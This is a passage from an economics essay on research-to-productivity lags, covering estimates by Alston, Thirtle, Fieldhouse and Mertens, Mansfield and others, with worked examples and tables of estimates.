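
Griliches advised assuming a shape for the lag because more elaborate regressions cannot recover information that the spending data do not contain. As he put it in 1979, "our desires have to be kept within the bounds of our means". Taking the shape from prior knowledge is reasonable if that knowledge is good and the results don't vary much when the shape changes.

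In their 1998 paper, Alston and colleagues argued that both conditions had failed. They tabulated 246 estimates of the return to farm research, of which 122 assumed a lag of less than 15 years and only 24 a lag of more than 30. Many early economists lacked long data series. In 1964, Griliches used the average of spending one and six years earlier. Shorter lags tended to go with higher estimated returns, as one would expect if truncation (setting all weights beyond a chosen year to zero) biases the results.

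A small example shows how truncation does this. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in research spending raises productivity by 0.1 per cent after five years and by a further 0.3 per cent after 25 years, so the total elasticity is 0.4. An economist with a short data series includes only spending five years ago. If spending has always grown at 4 per cent a year, productivity grows by:

`0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 per cent a year`

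The regression compares this with the 4 per cent growth in its one variable and gives an elasticity of 1.6 / 4, or 0.4, after five years. The total is right, but the estimate places three-quarters of the effect twenty years too early. Someone relying on this estimate who needed results within ten years would expect all of the benefit in that time but get only a quarter of it.

The total goes wrong too when growth changes. Suppose that spending 25 years ago was growing at 6 per cent while more recent spending grew at 2 per cent:

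`0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.0 per cent a year`

Now the regression gives 2.0 / 2, or an elasticity of 1.0, which is two and a half times the true total. The rapid growth of the old spending is still raising productivity, and the regression attributes that effect to the slower growth of the recent spending. US farm research spending has followed roughly this pattern, since its growth slowed in the 1970s. If the two growth rates were swapped, the estimate would be 0.2, half the true total. So when spending is on a rising trend, truncation always shifts the estimated effect towards the early years of the lag, but it can make the estimated total too high or too low.

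### Tests of long lags

In 1989, Philip Pardey and Barbara Craig made the first serious attempt to estimate the length of the lag from the data. They estimated a separate weight for each year and found that research could affect US farm output for at least thirty years. Thirty years was about the longest lag they tried, so it is a lower limit. David Schimmelpfennig and Colin Thirtle did the same for the UK, with less clear results.

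In 1998 Alston and colleagues tried to allow for an infinite lag without needing infinite data. They separated two things that most economists combine: the time research takes to add to knowledge, which may be limited, and the time for which that knowledge lasts. Their stock loses a share d each year and gains an increment I, which depends on the logarithms of spending over the last L years:

`K_t = (1 − d) × K_(t-1) + I_t`

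`TFP_t = p + q × K_t`

where p and q are constants, and a term for the weather is left out here for simplicity. Nobody can observe K, but the equations allow the economist to remove it. Writing the productivity equation for the year before, multiplying it by (1 − d) and subtracting it from this year's equation gives:

`TFP_t = d × p + q × I_t + (1 − d) × TFP_(t-1)`

Last year's productivity now represents the effect of all older research. If d is 1, that term disappears, leaving the usual model with a finite lag. Alston and colleagues could therefore test the usual model by checking whether last year's productivity helps explain this year's.

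They used national data on productivity for 1949 to 1991 and spending from 1890. With a separate weight for each year and no term for last year's productivity, they could not shorten the lag below 30 years, again the longest they tried in that form. That regression had only nine more observations than coefficients. When they added last year's productivity, spending from 4 to 18 years earlier was enough. The estimated depreciation rate was then about 21 per cent, but the estimate was so imprecise that any rate from zero to 30 per cent was consistent with it.

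Polynomial lags let them test longer periods. The table gives the sum of squared errors for several models of the same productivity series.

| Model | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Quadratic lag, 20 years | 12,132 |
| Quadratic lag, 30 years | 2,140 |
| Quadratic lag, 35 years | 1,149 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial, years 4 to 50 | 879 |
| Huffman and Evenson's trapezoid | 2,123 |
| Last year's productivity and weather, no research | 1,641 |

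The evidence against a 20-year quadratic lag is strong, but evidence about the exact length beyond 35 years is much weaker. Alston and colleagues could not choose between 45 and 50 years, and they note that tests of lag length have little power and tend to select too many lags. Once their model included research lags of up to 43 years, adding the previous year's productivity no longer significantly improved the fit, so they cannot tell from their data whether the lag is infinite or ends after about 45 years.

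The model in the last row contains no research, yet it fits better than one with the standard trapezoid, because last year's productivity follows any slow trend closely. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a particular lag is right.

The best polynomials also had two peaks, around years 5 and 30, a shape that a gamma lag or a trapezoid cannot produce. Alston and colleagues suggest that the early peak could come from applied research and advice to farmers and the later one from more basic work, but they say that this may be reading too much into the curve.

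The 48-state study avoided some of these problems by using many states at once. It found a lag of 50 years, with most of the effect occurring within 35. These results are stronger evidence for a long lag than for any particular peak. Alston and colleagues chose the logarithmic model partly because it matched their expectations about how research works, so those expectations helped shape the estimate.

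The UK study shows how much the assumed shape matters. Before fitting any lag, Thirtle and colleagues explained 98 per cent of the variation in farm productivity with a single number for each year, research spending twelve years earlier. Farm size alone explained 94 per cent, and the number of farm machinery patents alone explained 91 per cent. They then fitted seven versions of the lag to much the same data:

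| Lag shape | Patents in the model | Elasticity | Timing of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, zero at both ends | Yes | 0.20 | Starts after 3 years and lasts 25 |
| Trapezoid | Yes | 0.17 | 35 years, as assumed |
| Quadratic, free at both ends | Yes | 0.29 | Significant in years 5 to 23 |
| Beta | No | 0.11 | Concentrated in the later years |
| Beta | Yes | 0.32 | Significant in years 6 to 19 |
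| Fourth-degree polynomial | Yes | 0.52 | Peaks at years 3 and 20 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial, lags for both types of patent | Yes | 0.23 | Significant in years 7 to 21 |

The beta lag is a curve with one hump that can put more weight on early or late years. Thirtle and colleagues also tried a gamma lag, but the estimation never converged. They took this to mean that the gamma shape, which puts more weight on early years, was wrong for their data.

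The elasticities range from 0.11 to 0.52. In the sixth model, research has no detectable effect 11 to 17 years later, when its effect is largest in the other models. Thirtle and colleagues prefer the seventh model, which has one hump and separate lags for machinery and chemical patents. It is probably the best of these models, but the elasticity more than halved when they changed how the patents entered the equation.

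The lags are also shorter than the American ones, partly because the spending data start in 1940, which makes longer lags hard to detect. The most informative event in the UK is ambiguous. Research spending grew quickly until 1981 and then fell. Productivity grew by almost 2 per cent a year until 1983 and then by 0.2 per cent a year until 2005. The two-year delay suggests a very short lag. With a 25-year hump, the stock would normally keep growing for some years after a cut, because even reduced spending is larger than the 1950s spending it replaces. But patent counts and farm sizes stopped growing at about the same time, and either could account for much of the sudden slowdown.

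Economists can also treat the lag as uncertain. Baldos, Viens and colleagues (2019), in *R&D Spending, Knowledge Capital, and Agricultural Productivity Growth*, used Bayesian statistics, which start from a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and revise it using the data. This gives a range of likely weights for each year. A preliminary version, *On the linkages in U.S. public R&D spending* (2015), explains the method. They assumed a gamma lag of 50 years, let its two parameters vary, and centred the starting distribution on the values that had fitted best in the 48-state study. The productivity data ran from 1949 to 2011.

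They found considerable uncertainty about the weights, and concluded that research may take longer to pay off than economists had thought. Reporting that uncertainty reflects what the data can show better than giving a single best lag. But the result doesn't independently confirm a long lag, because the starting distribution came from a study of the same country over mostly the same decades, and the method could not have produced a lag from a different family or one longer than 50 years. The disagreement about functional form also remains, since their best-fitting model was linear, whereas the preferred model in the 48-state study used logarithms.

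In the most recent of these tests, Wang and colleagues rejected the industrial lag models and estimated an elasticity of 0.21. They had estimated 0.28 in an earlier version of the paper, so their estimate fell by a quarter even though they preferred a 50-year gamma lag both times.

### Shared trends and missing research

Two series that both rise over time will look related in a regression even if neither affects the other. The risk is greatest when the series have a unit root, meaning that shocks never fade and the series drift instead of returning to a fixed trend. Andersen advises testing for unit roots before estimating anything. If productivity and the knowledge stock both have one, the economist then tests whether they are cointegrated, meaning that some combination of the two stays around a fixed level. If they are, ordinary regression estimates their long-run relationship well.

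The results of these tests differ between countries. Alston and colleagues (1998) concluded that US farm productivity and the logarithm of research spending each followed a steady trend, without a unit root. Thirtle and colleagues found unit roots in all their UK series and evidence that the series were cointegrated. They also found that past research spending, patents and farm size helped predict productivity, while productivity did little to predict research spending.

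Cointegration makes a pure coincidence less likely, but it can't identify the lag. The knowledge stock and current spending are related by:

`ln K_t − ln R_t = ln (sum of w_n × R_(t-n) / R_t)`

The ratio of past to current spending depends only on how fast spending grew in between. If growth rates vary around a stable average, the ratio of the research stock to current spending also stays around a fixed level, whatever the weights. Stocks with a two-year lag and a fifty-year lag therefore both drift together with spending, and so with each other. If productivity is cointegrated with one, it is cointegrated with the other too. Thirtle and colleagues tested for cointegration using spending from a single earlier year, then found that the standard model for cointegrated series did not suit the long lags of research.

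Another way to guard against a shared trend is to add a time trend to the equation, so that the research stock has to explain more than steady growth. Andersen says economists usually leave it out because the stock is so smooth that it is collinear with the trend, which makes the research elasticity statistically insignificant. That is a weak reason, because without a trend the regression attributes to research all the steady growth that the other variables don't explain. Baldos and colleagues included a trend in their preliminary version.

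Missing data on research cause a similar problem. Private companies have paid for about half of US agricultural research since the 1950s, but their spending data are usually confidential. If the private stock has always been proportional to the public one, and the true elasticities are b1 for public research and b2 for private, a regression that contains only the public stock will estimate b1 + b2.

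US farm productivity grew by 1.78 per cent a year from 1949 to 2002. If public research spending had always grown at its long-run average of 3.8 per cent a year, and nothing else had raised productivity, the elasticity of productivity with respect to that spending would be 1.78 / 3.8, or about 0.47, whatever the shape of the lag. If private research had grown at the same rate and been equally effective, the elasticity for public research would be half that, about 0.23. These two rough figures span most of the published range.

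Andersen regards this omission as the biggest obstacle to estimating the elasticity and expects it to bias estimates upwards. Leaving out research from abroad can have the same effect. More than half of the genetic material in Pioneer 2375, the spring wheat with the long pedigree, came from outside the United States.

The UK results show that the bias can also go the other way. When Thirtle and colleagues left patents out of the beta lag, the elasticity of public research fell from 0.32 to 0.11 and its effect moved towards later years. They had expected the effect to appear sooner, because public research would pick up the quick effects of private work. They suggest that the two kinds of research may complement each other, but collinear variables in a short series could equally explain the instability. Either way, including private research in the model affects the estimated timing of public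 research's effect as well as its size.

### How to recognise an assumed lag

Many papers present a lag in the same table as their estimates, so a reader may not notice that the economist chose it beforehand. The clearest sign is that the paper cites an earlier study for the lag when it should have searched over alternatives. Several economists adopted Huffman and Evenson's trapezoidal lag unchanged. When Alston and colleagues looked for its origin in 1998, the only explanation they found was a sentence in a 1989 draft of Huffman and Evenson's book that mentioned comparing shapes by average squared error.

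If a paper reports one elasticity with a standard error, but no measure of uncertainty for the lag's peak or length, the economist probably fixed the lag weights before running the regression. The standard error is then correct only if those weights are right. Choosing the weights by grid search leaves the same problem unless the economist corrects for the search, because the standard error still treats the winning weights as if they were known in advance.

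If the estimated lag is as long as the longest one the economist tried, as with the thirty years in 1989, the data may have supported a longer one. Subtracting the length of the lag from the first year of productivity data gives the first year of spending that the stock needs. If the spending series starts later than that, as it did for the UK trapezoid, the economist has made up the early values.

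The best evidence that a study estimated its lag, rather than assumed it, is a table showing how much worse the rejected lags fit. If a lag that peaks at year 30 fits almost as well as the best-fitting lag, which peaks at year 24, the estimated peak is largely a matter of chance. The table should cover more than one functional form, because the choice of form can also move the peak.

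## Checking that research caused the productivity gain

A lag can fit the data well even if research did not cause the productivity gain, because whatever changed the research budget may also have affected productivity directly. Governments may spend more on research when growth raises tax revenue or to fight a recession, and less to fight inflation. They also fund research when scientists tell them that a breakthrough is close.

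Scientific opportunity is the hardest of these problems. Suppose a discovery in electronics would raise productivity by 3 per cent over ten years with or without public money, and Congress hears of it and raises research spending by 10 per cent. A regression would estimate an elasticity of 0.3 for research, even though the extra spending had no effect. That figure would look plausible, because it lies well inside the range that Andersen gives for farm research. Crises can bias the estimate either way. The oil shocks of the 1970s led the US government to spend more on energy research, and if they also slowed productivity, a regression would understate the effect of that research.

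Trying more lag shapes does not help with any of this. Economists need to find changes in research spending that happened for reasons unrelated to future productivity.

### Sorting budget changes by motive

Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for such changes in the records of Congress. They start from appropriations, the sums that Congress votes for each agency, because companies and universities can react to a vote long before the agency spends the money. Their data cover the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which together usually account for around 90 per cent of federal research spending.

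For each fiscal year from 1947 to 2019, they identified the agencies whose inflation-adjusted appropriations had risen by at least 5 per cent or fallen by at least 2.5 per cent. This gave 257 changes, about two-thirds of them increases. They then read presidential budgets and speeches, congressional committee reports and newspaper coverage to judge whether Congress had made each change in response to short-run economic conditions. Economists call this method narrative identification, and Christina and David Romer made it famous in 1989 by applying it to interest rates.

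They rejected 46 of the 257 changes, including the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus package and the cuts to NASA, the NIH and the NSF early in the Reagan administration. Most of the changes they kept had long-run aims, such as putting a man on the moon, fighting Nixon's "war on cancer" or carrying out the Human Genome Project. They found no case in which Congress raised research spending because a boom had brought in more tax revenue.

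The results barely change when Fieldhouse and Mertens use every budget change, including the 46, so all this reading made little difference. That suggests the business cycle has little influence on research budgets, but it doesn't test whether scientific opportunity influences them. Matt Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that Sputnik may have persuaded American politicians both that they were behind and that spending on space was likely to succeed, since Soviet engineers had just put a satellite into orbit. Excluding budgets that responded to recessions cannot remove the bias that arises when governments fund research because it already looks likely to succeed, so Fieldhouse and Mertens rely on statistical controls for it.

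### Local projections

Fieldhouse and Mertens track productivity after each budget change with local projections, a method Òscar Jordà proposed in 2005. It runs a separate regression for each delay, so the economist does not have to assume the shape of the lag beforehand.

They begin by measuring each change in appropriations against the size of the existing research stock:

`z_t = (change in appropriations in quarter t) / K_(t-4)`

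K is government research capital, a knowledge stock built with the perpetual inventory model, and K_(t-4) is its value a year earlier. Next they pick a delay of h quarters and regress productivity at that distance on the budget change:

`ln TFP_(t+h) = c_h + g_h × z_t + controls + u_(t+h)`

At h = 20, the coefficient g_20 measures how much higher productivity is five years after a budget change of size one. They repeat the regression for every h from 0 to 59. Plotting the sixty coefficients in order gives an impulse response, the path of productivity after the change. The same procedure with K in place of productivity shows how much the research stock rose.

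Finally, they rescale the results so that the peak increase in the research stock is 1 per cent. If a budget change had raised the stock by 5 per cent and productivity by 1 per cent, they would report a productivity gain of 0.2 per cent.

The controls let the regression compare quarters that looked alike beforehand. They include the previous four quarters of productivity, appropriations, capacity utilisation, government and business research capital, and news about future military spending. Share prices in the high-tech, manufacturing and health industries are meant to control for scientific opportunity. Investors bid up shares when they hear of a promising technology, so if Congress was only reacting to the same news, share prices should already account for the later gain. This works for discoveries that a listed company can profit from, but less well for a result in physics that no company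 owns.

Estimating one coefficient per delay gives noisy results, as estimating separate lag weights does. Fieldhouse and Mertens smooth the results a little by using four-quarter averages of productivity.

### What followed civilian and defence appropriations

With quarterly data for 1948 to 2021, they found that productivity did not change significantly for several years after an increase in civilian ("nondefense") appropriations. It then rose slowly, and the gain became clearly significant between 8 and 15 years after the vote. By the end of that period, it was about 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent added to government research capital.

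The size and timing vary with the controls, as a selection of their checks shows. The figures are percentage gains in productivity.

| Version of the model | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Adding public infrastructure | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Adding business capital other than research | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Adding the relative price of research | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
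| Two quarters of past controls instead of four | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Six quarters of past controls instead of four | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The gain after ten years is positive and significant in every row, but its path over time is much less certain. With six quarters of controls, the effect is largest around the middle of the period and is no longer significant at the end. With the price of research, it is still growing at the end. In the baseline, the 95 per cent confidence interval at five years runs from −0.03 to 0.19, which includes both zero and an effect as large as the final gain.

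Other measures of research activity moved in a plausible order. The numbers of researchers and new books on technology rose three to eight years after the vote. An index of patents, weighted by how much they raised the owner's share price, was up by as much as 2 per cent between years 7 and 13. New doctorates in science and engineering increased after seven or eight years, about the time it takes to win a grant, recruit a student and supervise the degree. This sequence makes the causal reading more convincing, because a coincidence would have to produce all of it as well as the rise in productivity.

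Defence appropriations produced no such pattern. The baseline estimate shows a productivity gain between years 2 and 8, followed by a decline that is mostly not statistically significant. Patents and doctorates fell for a time. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore found no lasting gain from defence research within 15 years.

Their evidence on civilian research depends heavily on a single period. NASA received most of the extra civilian money, largely during the space race. When they leave out all NASA appropriations, productivity still rises by a similar amount, and somewhat sooner, but the estimate is much less precise. Dropping the late 1950s and early 1960s from the data makes the results only marginally significant, and in a few versions not significant. As Clancy notes, a study of one country over about 70 years has few observations, even with quarterly data.

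### The elasticity and the return

The 0.2 per cent gain includes indirect effects. For each extra dollar of civilian research capital, the stock of public structures, such as schools, universities and roads, rose by as much as 1.46 dollars after about eight years. State and local governments built most of the additional structures. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that a growing economy needed more of them, and that federal grants to universities also help pay for buildings.

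To isolate the effect of research, they subtract the gain that the extra infrastructure would produce, using an infrastructure elasticity of 0.08 from earlier studies. They then regress the adjusted productivity response on the response of research capital, using one point per year for 15 years. The slope is the elasticity, 0.11, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.09 to 0.15. Since civilian research makes up about half of government research capital, the elasticity for the civilian stock alone is about 0.06.

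A plain correlation would have overstated the effect of public research on productivity. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) plot ten-year changes in productivity against ten-year changes in public research capital, after applying the same controls, and get a slope of 0.17. Their causal estimate is 0.15 without an allowance for infrastructure and 0.11 with one. Most of the gap between 0.17 and 0.11 comes from roads and schools, and a smaller part from the motives of politicians.

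The return follows from the elasticity and the size of the stock:

`gross return = elasticity × output / research capital`

Government research capital has averaged about 6 per cent of GDP, so the return is roughly 0.11 / 0.06, or a little over 180 per cent. An extra dollar of research capital therefore raises output by about 1.80 dollars a year for as long as the government maintains that capital. Their reliable estimates range from 140 to 210 per cent. Subtracting depreciation of 16 per cent a year gives the net return.

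They also express this as a benefit-cost ratio. Keeping an extra dollar of research capital in place forever costs 1 dollar now plus 16 cents a year, which has a present value of 3.29 dollars at a discount rate of 7 per cent. At their preferred estimate of the return, 171 per cent, the benefits have a present value of 24.43 dollars, about 7.4 times the cost. CBO's ratio for civilian research is similar, at 7.6. The calculation assumes that benefits start as soon as the stock rises, so any gestation lag would lower the ratio.

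These figures have come down since 2023. The first version of the paper gave returns of 150 to 300 per cent, according to a summary by ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank. In *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, an article for general readers about an early version, Fieldhouse and Mertens credited government research with about a quarter of postwar productivity growth. They now say a fifth. The estimates also depend on the depreciation rate used to build the stock. With no depreciation the elasticity is 0.18, and with twice the official rates it is 0.09. A version that holds the elasticities of civilian and defence capital constant gives returns of only 85 to 140 per cent.

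Even the lowest of these is higher than the 55 per cent that Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated for private research in 2013. Part of the difference may be that 34 per cent of federal civilian research spending goes to basic research, compared with 6 per cent of private research spending.

### Why the response is not a set of lag weights

It is tempting to read the productivity response as a lag of eight to fifteen years. But lag weights run from the outlay, and after a civilian appropriation government research spending hardly changes for six quarters. It peaks after about six years, declines gradually, and drops below its original path after ten to twelve years. Ten years after the vote, some of the money is eight years old and some has only just left the Treasury. The productivity response mixes all of it:

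`response in year h = sum of s_k × w_(h-k), for k = 0 to h`

Here s_k is the extra spending k years after the vote and w_n is the lag weight, leaving aside a scale factor.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose extra spending rises in a straight line from zero in year 1 to a peak in year 6, then falls back to zero in year 12. The table applies three of the earlier lag profiles to this spending and gives the productivity response as a share of its eventual peak.

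| Lag profile | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation, no gestation lag | 54% | 95% | 45% | 9 |
| Trapezoid, 35 years | 2% | 36% | 89% | 19 |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 24 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% | 31 |

Productivity peaks nine years after the vote even under the perpetual inventory model, so a response that takes a decade to build up is compatible with a very short lag.

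The comparison does count against the slowest profile. If federal civilian research followed the gamma lag that peaks at year 24, the gain in year 10 would be about a twentieth of the gain in year 15. The estimated gain in year 15 is 0.19 per cent, so the gain in year 10 would be roughly 0.01 per cent. The estimate for year 10 is 0.16 per cent, and its interval starts at 0.08. Part of the measured gain comes from infrastructure, which may raise productivity faster than research does, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The trapezoid lag predicts about 0.08 per cent in year 10, at the lower end of the interval.

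The geometric profile fits badly in a different way, because it falls by half between years 10 and 15 while the baseline estimate does not fall at all. The cause may be the invented spending path. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that research capital, which also depreciates at about 16 per cent, had declined only modestly by year 15, so actual spending probably faded more slowly than the invented path does.

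Their elasticity of 0.11 depends on the geometric profile, which assumes that productivity moves with the current research stock. They defend this assumption by showing that, after adjusting for infrastructure, productivity and research capital have nearly proportional hump-shaped responses. This gives some support for a short lag, but their intervals are so wide that a gestation lag of a year or two would probably pass the same test.

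A research effect that becomes statistically significant after eight years may have started earlier but been too small at first to stand out from the noise. Labour productivity, for instance, begins to rise after three years.

The regressions stop 15 years after a budget change. Productivity was still higher at that point, so the gain may last for decades or fade soon afterwards. Extending the regressions would not help much. Measuring an effect after 15 years requires 15 years of data following the budget change, which already excludes votes after early 2007. Measuring one after 30 years would exclude all votes after the early 1990s, and the 74 years of data contain only two separate periods of that length. The space race would dominate the result even more than it does now. Fieldhouse and Mertens already warn that confidence intervals at long delays tend to be too narrow.

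In the published version of *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) apply their estimates to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that authorised more federal research. They calculate that if Congress appropriated all the money, productivity would rise within a few years and be 0.2 to 0.4 per cent higher after seven years or more. In the best year, the extra civilian research would add over 40 billion dollars to output, more than the act's research provisions would cost over a decade. The timing in these projections comes from the earlier estimates, so it adds no new evidence about the lag. A funder who needs results within five years should give more weight to the direct estimate for year 5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

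### Other ways to isolate the effect

Other economists have looked for accidental variation in different places, and most of them can see only part of the effect.

Arnaud Dyèvre's *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2024) compares the productivity of American firms that were more and less exposed to changes in federal agencies' budgets between 1950 and 2020. A firm is more exposed to an agency whose research is close to its own technology. For example, a firm with many solar patents is close to the Department of Energy's research, and a drug company is close to the NIH's. Economists call comparing firms this way a shift-share design.

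*Essays in innovation and growth* (Dyèvre, 2024) uses a second source of random variation. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners at random, and some examiners are more lenient, so a firm may be surrounded by more patents from other firms through luck alone.

Dyèvre found that a 1 per cent decline in the public research relevant to a firm lowers its productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 per cent. He had put the figure at 0.17 per cent in a draft five months earlier, so the size of the effect is far from settled. According to Clancy, the gain is detectable after five years, sooner than in the national data. This is plausible, since firms working in the same field as an agency should hear of its results first. But a comparison between firms misses any benefit that reaches all of them equally, and it is weak evidence of how long the national effect takes.

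Studies with similar designs can also disagree about who benefits. Dyèvre found the largest gains in small firms. *Heterogeneous Effects of Public R&D Spillovers and Structural Change*, a working paper that uses a shift-share design and firm data for the same seventy years, reports that large, old and research-intensive firms gain most. It also estimates that a 1 per cent increase in public research spillovers raises value added per worker by 1.51 per cent in manufacturing and 0.33 per cent in services.

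Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied NASA's contracts with companies during the moon mission. As Fieldhouse and Mertens summarise the study, manufacturing output and employment rose and stayed higher in the counties and industries that received the work, but local productivity showed no lasting gain. In the Fieldhouse and Mertens data, however, NASA's appropriations alone raised national productivity by about 0.2 per cent. Both findings could be right if the knowledge spread across the country, because a comparison of counties cannot detect that. Alternatively, the national estimate may include the effect of something else that happened in the 1960s. John Fernald has argued that building the highways gave productivity a large one-time boost. If so, assuming a constant infrastructure elasticity attributes too much of that decade's growth to research.

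Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's funding rules to show that its grants lead to more private patents in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. This links public research to private invention in one sector, but it doesn't measure productivity, and patents can even be a misleading sign of it. Tania Babina and colleagues studied sharp cuts in federal funding at 22 universities and found that the affected researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies, yet produced more patents, though these were cited less. Private funders had replaced some of the federal money and had different aims.

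Two other studies use national data, as Fieldhouse and Mertens do, but start from spending instead of appropriations. Vincenzo De Lipsis and colleagues identify changes in government research spending by limiting how variables can respond to one another within a short period. They found that public research draws in private investment and raises output in the long run. Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico pick out the changes that best explain movements in research spending over the following year, and find that productivity rises gradually afterward. Both methods may date the start of the effect too late, since companies may learn of the money before the government spends it. It is still reassuring that both studies find a positive effect.

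### The disagreement over defence research

Antolin-Diaz and Surico also studied military spending as a whole and got a more favourable result than Fieldhouse and Mertens did for defence research. They found that a rise in military spending increases output and productivity in the long run, which they attribute to the larger share of the budget that then goes to research.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, studied industries in many rich countries and firms in France. They used predicted changes in defence research instead of actual changes because governments may favour industries that are already doing well. Private companies spent more on research when defence research rose. As Clancy reads their result, a lasting 1 per cent increase in defence research was associated with about 0.08 per cent higher productivity in the long run. Fieldhouse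 and Mertens found a larger gain for civilian research.

Some of this disagreement may come from mixing defence and civilian research. In the American data, a defence appropriation that adds a dollar of defence research capital is followed by up to 93 cents of extra civilian research capital. A study of military spending that does not separate the two could attribute the effects of civilian research to defence research. Clancy raises the same doubt about Moretti and colleagues' results, because defence and civilian research spending also tend to rise together in the countries they study.

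Defence research is likely to spread slowly because much of it is secret and because defence appropriations pay mostly for development, which gets up to 66 cents of each extra dollar. Civilian appropriations put a larger share into basic research. The benefits of defence research may take longer than 15 years to appear. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced clusters of technology companies in the postwar United States back to research that the government funded during the Second World War. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not include that period because they lacked detailed spending data.

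Their own estimate is consistent with this. The elasticity they get from defence appropriations is −0.13, with an interval from −1.20 to 0.04. Other versions give estimates as high as 0.20, with even wider intervals. When they calculate how much government research has contributed to growth, they assume that defence research has no effect, which their data can neither confirm nor reject.

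## Which lag to use for basic research

A common rule of thumb puts the lag for basic research at five to twenty years. Much of that range comes from differences in what economists measured. Estimates near five years mostly cover the time from company spending, or from an existing scientific result, to a patent or first sale. Those near twenty cover the time from a public grant or published paper to higher productivity in an industry. A funder deciding whether to pay for new basic research needs an estimate near twenty years, or possibly slightly longer.

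### Why patents give the shortest lags

Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman defined the total lag of a research project as the average time between the first spending and the first revenue, and split it at the project's completion. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2019) uses the date of a patent application to mark that point. A study that stops at the patent application leaves out the product's launch and the years in which customers and competitors adopt it.

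The shortest estimate is of this kind. Hall, Hausman and Griliches (1984), in *Patents and R&D*, studied US manufacturing firms in the 1970s and found that most of the effect of research spending on patenting came in the first year. Their data covered many firms but few years, so a firm's patents could depend on spending from before the data began. They tried to correct for this by estimating how each firm's spending moved over time. It was close to a random walk, in which each year's figure is last year's plus an unpredictable change. Neither this method nor a second one gave strong evidence of a long lag, but they concluded that their sample was not very informative about the length of the lag.

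The one-year figure may also understate how long research takes. A firm that has just made a promising invention may file for a patent and raise its development budget in the same year. Spending and patents would then rise together even if the work behind the invention had taken a decade.

Patents take longer when the knowledge is new to the firm. Bastianin and colleagues studied companies that received their first order from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, between 1995 and 2008, comparing those that were already suppliers with those that were not yet. Suppliers filed more patents and were more likely to file their first one, but these effects appeared only five to eight years after the first order. In interviews with 28 suppliers, 75 per cent reported a large effect on their technical know-how, while the effect on sales and new customers was weaker. The firms learned from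 building magnets, vacuum systems and electronics for physicists, so the estimate describes a by-product of basic research rather than the time taken to use a discovery in physics.

### From a finding to a first sale

The best-known short figure, seven years, comes from Mansfield (1991), *Academic research and industrial innovation*, which surveyed research executives at a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries. Mansfield asked them which of the products and processes their firms launched between 1975 and 1985 would have been delayed by at least a year, or never developed, without recent academic research. About 11 per cent of new products and 9 per cent of new processes met this criterion. For these, he collected the time between the academic finding and the first commercial introduction.

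The mean lag was 7.0 years, with a standard error of about 0.6. It ranged from 4.2 years in instruments to 8.8 in drugs and 9.8 in metals, though the metals figure comes from only a few firms. Lags were longer at larger firms, by about 0.4 years for each extra billion dollars of annual sales.

Mansfield counted academic research as recent only if it took place within fifteen years of the launch, so no lag in his data could be longer than that. He chose this cutoff because he wanted a cautious estimate of the return to academic research, and because benefits that arrive after decades count for little once discounted. He also noted that some people in the drug industry thought fifteen years was too short.

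If a product needed several findings, he measured the lag from the last one. A product launched in 1982 that drew on findings from 1968, 1972 and 1975 has a lag of seven years in his data, although those findings were then about ten years old on average.

Measuring backward from successful products shortens the estimated lag further. Suppose academic findings take between 0 and 30 years to reach the market, with every delay equally likely, so that the true mean is 15 years. If the number of findings has grown by 5 per cent a year, there were only 37 per cent as many twenty years ago as there are today. Products now reaching the market therefore rest mostly on younger findings, and their average lag is about 11 years. Excluding findings older than 15 years lowers the average to 6.6 years. A survey result of seven years is therefore compatible with a true mean twice as long.

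Some evidence points the other way. Mansfield compared his result with data that Gellman had collected on innovations from 1953 to 1973, with no fifteen-year limit. Innovations based on academic research had an average lag of 7.2 years, well below the 11 that an uncapped survey would find in the example. But Gellman identified these innovations by asking whether the invention itself came from a university. An invention normally comes later than the science behind it, so he probably started counting later than Mansfield did. Mansfield also surveyed only large firms, and in Gellman's data firms with fewer than 100 employees carried out almost 60 per cent of the innovations based on academic research. If small firms move faster, Mansfield's sample made the lag look longer than it was.

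Mansfield (1998) repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994 and got similar overall results. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a website for notes on academic papers, the lag had shortened significantly. He kept the fifteen-year limit, so we can't tell from the new data whether the longest lags had shortened too.

When Mansfield turned his survey into a return on academic research, he assumed that money spent in a given year led to new products seven years later. His survey had measured from the finding, however, so this assumption leaves out the time it takes to do the research. He also assumed that other researchers would have produced the same findings eight years later. The firms had told him at least nine. In terms of lag weights, this gives a rectangle:

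`w_n = 1 for n = 7 to 14, and 0 otherwise`

The mean lag of this schedule is 10.5 years, 50% longer than the headline figure, because the benefits continue for several years after the first sale.

### From a paper to an industry's productivity

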